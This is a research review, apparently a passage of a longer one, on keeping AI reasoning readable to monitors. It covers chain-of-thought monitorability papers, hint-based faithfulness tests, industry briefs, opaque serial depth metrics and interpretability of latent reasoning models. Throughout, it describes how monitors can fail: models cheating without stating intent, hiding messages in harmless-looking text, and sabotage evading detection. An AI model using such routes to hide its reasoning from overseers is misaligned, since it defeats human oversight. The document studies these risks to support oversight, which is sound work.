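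No leading developer had announced a model that reasons as Agent-3 does. *AI 2027* had allowed for this, and named two other ways people could lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning, neither of which would require a new architecture. Developers might train models to think in an artificial language that is more efficient than English. Or they might train the English chain of thought to look nice, until models learned to pass messages to each other in text that seemed harmless to a monitor.

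## Calls to keep reasoning in natural language, July 2025 to January 2026

In July 2025 Korbak, Kokotajlo and 39 other researchers published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asking AI developers to protect readable reasoning while they still had it. Some of the researchers worked for companies that would have to act on the request, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper.

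In a post introducing the paper, Korbak and colleagues called monitoring a medium-term measure that might fail with a superintelligent system even if that system still reasoned in English. They hoped monitoring would give researchers more time to study capable models and practise other safety techniques "at an easier difficulty".

### Two reasons to expect a readable plan

The paper gives two reasons why a monitor might find a harmful plan in the text. The serial limit of transformers forces a model to write down part of any long plan, and models tend to write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published that November, added that models often fail to keep something out of their reasoning when a user tells them to.

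If a developer switched to a model that could carry a long plan in its hidden states, the model would not need to write the plan down. It might still tend to do so at first, but further training could remove that tendency without making the model any worse at its work.

Korbak and colleagues expected several pressures that could make written reasoning harder to monitor even without such a switch. More reinforcement learning could make the text less like ordinary English, as Demski had warned when o1 came out. By November, Korbak was seeing models use words in idiosyncratic ways, though he couldn't tell how much this hampered monitors. Developers might also train on the text directly, for example by giving a model a lower score when it writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI researchers had tried this and found that a model can learn to cheat without writing down its intention. Even training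 only on the answers may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A model trained to give harmless-looking answers may also start to write harmless-looking reasoning.

The remaining threat was a change of architecture. Korbak and colleagues cited Coconut and Huginn and warned that a latent reasoning model might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. In his talk, Korbak called this "probably most worrying" of the threats.

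### What developers were asked to do

The paper recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in their system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), along with the methods and their limitations. It also recommends that developers weigh those results alongside a model's capabilities when deciding whether to train or release it.

The paper by Korbak and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rule out latent reasoning. A company could publish a poor monitorability score for a latent reasoning model, decide that the model was worth deploying anyway, and still have done everything the paper asked. Korbak and colleagues argued that committing to preserve monitorability in its current forms might cause developers to miss "productive safety opportunities". Korbak repeated the point in November, when he said that most policy interventions in this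 area involve complex trade-offs. He thought the only one without a significant downside was measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions.

Developers did begin to measure monitorability. Korbak noted in the same talk that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started to discuss it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on 18 December 2025, introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, the researchers change one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated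 on a programming task. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be about as capable as a larger model that thinks briefly, and easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to produce an answer. OpenAI called this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and wrote that developers might have to accept it to release more capable models safely. The estimate is rough because the researchers trained each model only once, but it is one of the few attempts to measure how much extra computation readable reasoning needs, which Arike's collection of arguments had not done.

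OpenAI asked researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible", and said it planned to use the evaluations in its own decisions about models and data. It didn't say what score would lead it to reject a design.

### Is the reasoning too unfaithful to be worth keeping?

Preserving written reasoning makes little sense if it is mostly an explanation the model makes up after reaching its answer by other means. In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can be misleading and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Yoshua Bengio, a well-known deep learning researcher, co-wrote both this paper and the position paper. Their positions are compatible because a chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful.

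Much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from tests with hints. Researchers add a hint to a question that points to a particular answer, find cases where the hint changed the model's choice, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and in tests for the system cards of its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

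A larger test in March 2026 shows how much the result depends on where one looks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | 32.3% |
| In its answer only | 0.5% |
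| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in about 33%. A monitor that could read only the answers would miss most of these mentions, but even one that could also read the reasoning would find none in about one case in eight.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests treat every omission as a false account of the model's thinking. A chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a transformer computes a great deal in parallel and no list of written steps could include all of it.

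A reply more relevant to latent reasoning is that the usual hints are too easy. "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" takes no working out, so a model can use it within a single forward pass without writing about it. A plan to sabotage a company's software would take many dependent steps. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025), Emmons and several colleagues distinguished reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning that does part of the computing. They made the bad behaviour in earlier tests harder, so that the model couldn't manage it without writing. Emmons and colleagues later wrote, in a paper on legibility, that this forced the models to reveal their reasoning. Models could still learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

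METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the same idea a month later with many more hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The researchers first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7. They then replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that a model couldn't guess, and kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these problems when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

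They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. The answer to one is the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. For each clue, they measured the probability the model gave the right answer when it had to respond without writing anything first. All three clues they had copied from Anthropic were trivial by this measure, with a probability of at least 99%. The earlier tests had therefore checked for written reasoning in cases where the model didn't need any.

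With clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three doubtful cases in 21,272 attempts. But this figure depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a model only has to mention the clue or show every major step of working it out. In one of METR's illustrations, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the answer. This counts as faithful because the steps are there, even though the dream is made up. When METR required the models to mention the clue, they were unreliable even with clues this hard.

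A monitor may not need a model to report truthfully where an idea came from. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the clue the model had been given, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the attempts that had used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. Presumably o3 could often detect that the written reasoning never solved the problem.

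However, o3 wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest solutions. If only one attempt in a thousand involved a clue, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real one. METR had also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise mostly ignored, and using a clue is only a stand-in for sabotage. The experiment is good evidence that hard steps leave traces in the text of ordinary transformers, but weaker evidence that a company could catch rare misbehaviour in practice.

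If this reply to the unfaithfulness objection is right, the choice of architecture matters more. A model that could do long calculations in its hidden states might use METR's hardest clue without mentioning it, as Claude 3.7 did with the professor's hint.

### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

On 27 January 2026, the issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The brief recommends that developers publish evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also goes further than the position paper in its advice on design: "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning".

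The preference applies only until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal numbers directly, can provide as much insight as reading the text. The Forum judged that these methods couldn't do so yet, and that until they could, developers should count the loss of monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning.

The qualifier "all else equal" leaves companies considerable discretion. A company would adopt latent reasoning because it made models better or cheaper, and then all else would not be equal. A company losing customers to a rival would feel the most pressure to switch. The brief gives one example of the tradeoff, in which a developer might reject a change that slightly improves a model but makes its reasoning much harder to read. It gives no advice about a large improvement. It also describes its recommendations as factors that other considerations may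 override. For instance, the Forum allowed that process supervision, which trains a model on the quality of its reasoning steps, might prove to be the right approach even if it made monitoring less reliable.

The brief's wording is also vague about designs between an ordinary transformer and Coconut. A looped transformer can do more serial reasoning per token than an ordinary one, but it still has to write eventually, so a developer could argue that it "requires" a chain of thought. The brief sets no limit on how much serial reasoning a model may do between tokens.

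### Company policies and European law

Neither the position paper nor the brief binds any company. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) refers to the company's own "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its most advanced models. That policy concerns training, not architecture, so a company can follow it and still build a latent reasoning model.

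The policy goes back to o1. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's chain of thought mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. He wrote that OpenAI had since "strived to maintain the rule", which stops short of saying that it always did.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed chains of thought to the programs that graded its models during reinforcement learning. The mistake affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability and kept its policy against such exposure. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three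 of its models.

Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The graders had given similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant. But neither check would necessarily detect a rare effect. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader had marked it down each time. The accident affected 1.5% of attempts, so this would have happened in

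$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) The model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning looked normal in every other respect. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at about 3%.

The accident shows that a company can break a clear rule without noticing, even when it has good reasons to keep it. A rule about architecture would be harder to break by accident, because adding recurrence to a model is a deliberate choice.

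Anthropic had a different reason to avoid latent reasoning. In a risk report available by February 2026, it based part of its safety argument on the claim that its model had limited ability to reason opaquely. Switching to latent reasoning would undermine that claim, and the company would need another argument. But the report's argument was about one model and didn't commit Anthropic to avoiding latent reasoning in later ones.

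European law came closest to a binding obligation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning and filtering the training data among the measures a company might take against an unacceptable risk.

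Companies that sign the code also agree to give outside evaluators adequate access to their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists chains of thought as one example of what this access may include. OpenAI has signed the full code. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safety measures by the time the model goes on the market. But a company can't share reasoning that its model never wrote down, and none of these provisions requires companies to build models that reason in text.

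By September 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have promised not to use latent reasoning. That month, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research was still asking companies to publish a policy on the subject.

### What a promise could cover

Safety researchers disagreed about what such a promise should say. The opening post of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion online by August 2026, proposes that laboratories promise to test a model before using it internally. They would use it only if it couldn't complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers had tried hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could read the text, examine the hidden states or do both. The post takes no position on whether latent reasoning is dangerous. A model would pass if interpretability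 tools could follow its latent reasoning. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to improve its tools or go back to an earlier design.

One reply argued for a promise about architecture instead, because a test of the finished model comes too late. By then the company has spent a great deal of money, many people want to release the model, and retraining it would be extremely expensive. The commenter expected staff to argue over whether the test had been fair, and expected those arguments to favour release. Sabotage tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour researchers already know to look for, while someone reading a chain of thought may notice something unexpected.

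The proposer thought it would be easier to stop a latent reasoning model once there was clear evidence that it was harder to monitor. The commenter doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because a new architecture might make little difference at first but cause hidden reasoning to improve faster with each generation. It could take several generations for anyone to notice, and by then the company might depend on the design. The commenter suggested making both promises, and having companies publish their monitorability results instead of agreeing on a score that every model must reach.

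Others questioned whether anyone could write a workable rule. One participant thought "neuralese" and "monitorability" were too vague, and preferred the sabotage test because a laboratory could run it. Another thought developers would certainly have to deal with the possibility that written reasoning might become unreadable as ordinary models developed. This participant considered architectures that allow an unlimited number of hidden steps less likely to become a problem, at about 25%, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous. They also seemed easier to ban, because the number of steps a model can take without writing has a precise mathematical definition.

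## Measuring how deeply an architecture can compute without words, 2026

Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, proposed the mathematical definition in March 2026. Safety researchers had argued that a transformer must write down part of any long chain of reasoning, and the three wanted a number for how long the chain had to be. Counting layers nearly works, but people disagree about whether a normalisation step counts as a layer, and an attention layer takes more steps in sequence than a simple linear one.

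### Counting steps in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrowed their measure from complexity theory. They treat a model as a circuit of small operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. A million multiplications that can run at the same time add only one step, so depth measures only the work that has to happen in order.

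Most of the depth comes from sums. A gate takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds, with four sums in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second multiplies (one step), adds four numbers (two) and applies the activation function (one). The output multiplies (one) and adds four numbers (two), so the network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

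Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

The last ingredient is a decision about which points in the circuit people can read. For an ordinary reasoning model, these are the prompt and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the longest computation between readable points:

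$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u} \; \min_{C} \; \max_{P} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here *u* is any readable point, *C* is any circuit of permitted size that computes *u* from other readable points, and *P* is any path through *C*. In the pencil problem, the count restarts when the model writes "408". A model can therefore write thousands of tokens while barely increasing its opaque serial depth. If it uses continuous thoughts that people can't read, the count continues until it writes its answer.

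### Figures for Google's Gemma models

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is too hard, so the published figures are upper limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked them out by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
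| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts add even less depth. Going from 512 to 128,000 tokens adds 128 steps for the 12B model.

A hand calculation can take hours, so the team also released a program that calculates an answer from a model's code in seconds. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts. The team tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (11 billion in this case) for each token. The result was 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and the researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. Some of the gap is due to their model having 28 layers while Gemma has 48.

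Three months later, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from the same program. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters scored 21,235, while an ordinary version with 31 billion scored only 13,750. The higher score is an error, because the program counted a sorting step that groups tokens for efficiency, is later reversed, and adds nothing to the reasoning. Automatic scores therefore need to be checked by someone who knows what the code is for.

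A bigger difficulty is that the measured depth can depend on whether people can read a model's vectors, which can't be settled mathematically. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from each revision to the next. If people can't read the vectors, its depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. If they can, the same circuit has a depth of 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the figure to about a third.

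Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested two ways to judge whether a point in a model's computation is readable: check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see there, or look at what training pushed that point to represent. Words are readable mainly because models learn to write by imitating people, whereas a vector trained only to help solve problems isn't trained to imitate them.

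### Redwood's tests for readable text

Redwood Research turned the argument about training into a set of rules on 10 September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published a fuller version in November. Their measure is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the circuit counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

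- Pretraining taught the model to imitate material that people understand at that point. Code and images qualify as well as text.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with an obvious purpose, such as the one that ends a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The restriction on tokens excludes Coconut's hidden states, the mixtures in Soft Thinking and the invented vocabulary of abstract chain of thought. Without the ban on codes, a developer could get around this restriction by taking a latent reasoning model and training one translator to turn each hidden state into a long passage of English and another to turn the passage back into the hidden state. Every step would then pass through English words, but the words would only encode the hidden state.

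Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not trace errors back through a readable point, as Coconut's training does through its continuous thoughts. The small adjustments this produces can make a representation more useful to the next layer without giving it any meaning for a person. They think the other conditions already imply this requirement, but they state it separately because such training seems a likely way for reasoning to become unreadable.

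Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it produces strange text. A company could therefore work out a model's score before training it, from the design, the training plan and the intended settings. It could then reject a design before spending money on it, which would answer the complaint that tests of a finished model come too late.

NLS depth also uses more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For example, one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and apply an activation function. This lowers the upper limit for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 under the earlier rules to 1,954. Comparisons between raw depths therefore mean little unless the same method produced them. For secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend giving depth as a multiple of a public model's, much as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with GPT-4.

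### From layers to a number

For a standard transformer in which every layer can attend to the whole text, they give this approximation:

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in the hidden state, and *S* is the context length in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

The terms come from six sums that each layer does in sequence. Three run over vectors about as long as the hidden state and take log₂ *d* steps each. A fourth runs over a vector inside the layer's small network, which is usually four times as long, so it takes log₂ *d* + 2 steps. Attention compares vectors of about 128 numbers, which takes seven steps, and then adds up information from across the text, which takes log₂ *S* steps. Everything else takes about eight steps, so the constant term is 2 + 7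 + 8 = 17.

Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Its depth is about

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the hidden state adds only 240 steps to the depth, and doubling the context adds 60. Running all 60 layers twice for each token doubles the depth to about 10,320 steps. If the model instead takes 1,000 latent steps without writing anything readable, the depth is about 5.16 million.

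The approximation seems good enough for comparisons like these. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to the detailed count of 1,954. Some of that agreement is luck, because two errors partly cancel. Most of Gemma's layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and its internal network is wider than the formula assumes.

No open-weight model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would have been surprised to find a secret one at more than twice that. Depth had grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If developers increase parameters and training data together, as standard scaling rules recommend, depth grows with the eighth root of training compute. At a fivefold increase in compute each year, the yearly growth in depth is

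$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

which means a doubling every three to four years. Running the whole stack of layers twice would add that much at once. A thousandfold increase would take more than 30 years at the same rate, and a company could get it from one model with 1,000 latent steps.

Short chains of latent reasoning add much less depth. By the same formula, one pass through GPT-2 has a depth of about 800, so the six continuous thoughts in Coconut's main tests have a total depth of about 4,800, slightly less than a single ordinary pass through the 60-layer model. People worried about what a large version of Coconut could do with thousands of thoughts, and the calculation supports that concern.

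### How the designs compare

| Design | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One forward pass, however much the model writes |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | One revision |
| Mamba and similar models | Moderately more than a transformer of the same size |
| Looped transformer | Depth of the loop × number of loops |
| Coconut, Soft Thinking, abstract chain of thought | One forward pass × number of latent steps |
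| Full-bandwidth transformer | One forward pass × number of tokens |

The full-bandwidth transformer scores high even though it writes a normal chain of thought, because information can always bypass the words through its hidden state. If the 60-layer model worked this way and wrote 10,000 tokens, its depth would be about 52 million.

Because Mamba's updates are linear, they can be combined in pairs, like numbers in a sum, so eight updates take three rounds and a million take about 20. Software normally runs Mamba one token at a time, but this doesn't affect the measurement because depth is defined by the shallowest possible circuit. DeltaNets, a related family used in the open-weight model Kimi-K3, need somewhat more depth than Mamba but still far less than one step per token.

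Looped transformers are harder to classify because their depth depends partly on how they store attention data. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, so a looped model can fall within the normal range. But besides Huginn's ordinary design, Geiping and colleagues described a way to save memory by letting different loops share stored attention data. An early loop at one token can then use what a late loop produced at the previous token, so hidden results can pass along the whole text. Sheffield and colleagues note that depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which can take a model far outside the normal range. A company that reports only its number of loops per token therefore leaves out whether the loops share this data, which is needed to judge the model's depth.

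Similarly, written notes that a model saves to memory and reads later don't add depth, but stored vectors do, because a chain of them can continue from one task to the next. Sheffield and colleagues also count models that adjust their own weights while working on a problem, since the adjustment could carry a late result back to an early layer. They are less sure about this case and think a reasonable definition could treat some of these methods more leniently.

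The two research groups disagree about whether Soft Thinking is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count its mixtures as readable because they consist of known tokens and the model has had no new training. They cite Wu and colleagues' finding that only a few of the possible lines of reasoning matter in practice. The mixtures are opaque under Redwood's rules because pretraining never taught the model what a sum of several words means. The evidence favours Brown-Cohen and colleagues for the models tested so far. Redwood's rules are safer for a model later trained to make better use of the mixtures, and applying them requires no experiment.

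Both groups give text diffusion a low score if each revision passes only tokens to the next, though both have some reservations about this. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Sheffield and colleagues expect such drafts to be harder to follow than a chain of thought, because the whole text can change at once. They considered requiring a model to produce only a few tokens per step, but left that out of the main definition.

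### Where the score misleads

A model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its written reasoning into private jargon. Redwood chose this deliberately. A definition that required clean English would encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look nice, which the Frontier Model Forum had advised against. It would also make the score impossible to calculate before training. The drawback is that a company could report a low, steady NLS depth for years while its models' reasoning became impossible to follow.

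One possible remedy is to have another model reword the reasoning as it is written and check that performance holds up, much as Kokotajlo's Paraphraser would. Sheffield and colleagues encourage companies to run this test but left it out of the definition, because it requires a finished model and current models may not pass a strict version.

There are also false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has an unusually high score because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, each about 100 steps deep:

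$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They suggest that a company could explain such a case by disclosing how little computation the steps take, and that a better measure might give less weight to paths that involve very little computation. Kimi-K3 also scores high for its number of layers, and they find that score harder to dismiss. They consider the model somewhat more worrying than an ordinary transformer, though probably less so than one that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

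Depth can also miss a danger because it counts only steps in sequence. Suppose a company already runs thousands of deeply recurrent agents that write to each other in English, and then lets them exchange vectors instead. The longest path might barely change, but people would no longer be able to read the agents' messages. Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the total computation that doesn't pass through readable text, which would jump when the agents stopped using words. For a single agent, this measure wouldn't distinguish well between an ordinary transformer and a recurrent one, because both do similar amounts of hidden computation and the recurrent one only arranges it in a longer sequence.

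Even a correct score is only an upper limit on what a model could do without writing, and two models with the same depth can differ greatly in what they manage. Developers can train a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass without changing its depth. A shallow model might also learn from the outputs of a much deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues worry that it could pick up skills it would never have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text, and they want companies to disclose this kind of training.

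Redwood justifies the measure with the same argument as the 2025 position paper, that a model has to reason through long harmful plans in text. Sheffield and colleagues think this applies to projects such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model, but they describe part of the argument as a hope.

No one has shown that models with a higher score are harder to monitor in practice. The closest thing to a test is DiffusionGemma, which counts as a deep model under Redwood's rules, but Engels and colleagues found it about as monitorable as the Gemma 4 model it came from. They warn that this may not last, because heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make its vectors much harder to understand. They also tested it on answers that ran over several blocks of text, where it behaves more like an ordinary model, so they may have missed reasoning hidden within a single block.

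## Attempts to read latent reasoning, 2025 to 2026

If researchers could recover a model's reasoning from its hidden states as reliably as from written text, developers would lose much less by adopting latent reasoning. Biddulph guessed that existing interpretability methods would work on continuous thoughts, and this has mostly held for small models doing school arithmetic.

### School arithmetic in Coconut and CODI

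The simplest way to read a continuous thought is to convert it into tokens and look at the highest-scoring ones, without feeding them back to the model. Hao and colleagues had tried this on a few problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did it systematically in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) for Coconut and CODI, each with GPT-2 and with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models' answers depended on their latent thoughts. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the two tests with invented categories, the models almost always gave the same answer without the thoughts, much as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had found for Coconut. Thoughts that don't affect the answer reveal little about how a model reasons, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe concentrated on school math, where the models did use their thoughts.

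In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, so she spends 10 × 3 = 30 minutes on crosswords, 5 × 8 = 40 on sudokus, and 30 + 40 = 70 in total. When the researchers converted the latent thoughts of the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut into tokens, the top token was 30 at an early position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end. The numbers being multiplied scored highly just before each product appeared.

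To check for this pattern across the whole test, they wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers in a known solution among the ten highest-scoring tokens of each thought. Among problems that Coconut's GPT-2 had answered correctly, the program found a complete solution 65% of the time, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. The other three models usually represented the intermediate results but not the numbers that produced them. For those models, the program found 65–71% of solutions with the question's numbers and only 8–17% without. Even the best of five solutions from unrelated problems matched no more than 8% of the time, so few of these matches are likely to be coincidences.

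That program needs a correct solution in advance, which a safety monitor usually wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method guesses which calculation produced the number in each thought, then changes the question to test the guess. If Carmen's crosswords took 12 minutes instead of 10, a thought that represents 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 36. With Coconut's GPT-2, the method confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, which need more explaining and make up about two thirds of the model's answers to these school problems.

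Finding the right numbers also doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied this by replacing one of a model's six thoughts with zeros and letting the model continue. They used Coconut and CODI with three base models, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, losing a single thought changed the answer in 10–20% of cases or more for several of the models. On common-sense questions it mostly changed fewer than 10%, and stronger base models changed their answers less often on both. (Zeros are unlike anything a model would produce for itself, so some of these changes may come from the strange input and not from the missing information.)

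They also measured how much changing one thought shifted the model's predictions at each later one. In models that write out their steps, a change mostly affected the next step. In the latent models, the effect often skipped the steps in between, and in Coconut an early thought frequently had its main effect on the last. The arithmetic explains some of this, since the model doesn't need Carmen's 30 until it has also worked out the 40. But the models that wrote out their steps skipped far less on the same kind of problem. Someone who reads the latent thoughts in order, like a written solution, could therefore misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

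The choice of reading method matters too. For yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied between attempts, Li and colleagues scored how much support each thought gave to the weaker of the two answers:

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

Calculating these probabilities from a fixed answer template gave a low score from the start, as if the model had already chosen an answer. Inserting the thought into a separate test prompt gave a score that stayed much higher until the final thought. A monitor using only the first method would have missed that the other answer was still possible.

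Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the latent thoughts may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. Biddulph had welcomed Coconut's use of written solutions for the same reason. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining would be less likely to represent its steps as familiar words.

### DiffusionGemma's drafts

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters, far more than any of these models, and it handles ordinary chatbot tasks. It passes one vector for each position in the draft from one revision to the next. Each vector is a mixture of tokens, as in Soft Thinking, and could in principle carry information about every token in the vocabulary.

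Engels and colleagues removed most of that information to find out how much of it the model uses. They kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Under either rule, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The lower of the model's two depth figures is based on this result.

To check whether the listed tokens meant anything, the team collected lists from 800 real user prompts and compared them with DiffusionGemma's final text. Under the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word within ten positions in the final text, even in the first revisions. The test is lenient, because a common word could match by chance at any of 21 positions, but the result suggests that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the coming text and little separate reasoning. Under the top-eight rule,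 many of the tokens were unrelated to the final text. Most of these are probably noise, but the team couldn't rule out that they carried hidden information.

Some reasoning disappeared from the finished text. The team asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor could see this only if it had access to the intermediate drafts. In another test, the team asked DiffusionGemma to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning. It first wrote 9, filled in the reasoning further down, and then changed the answer to 8.

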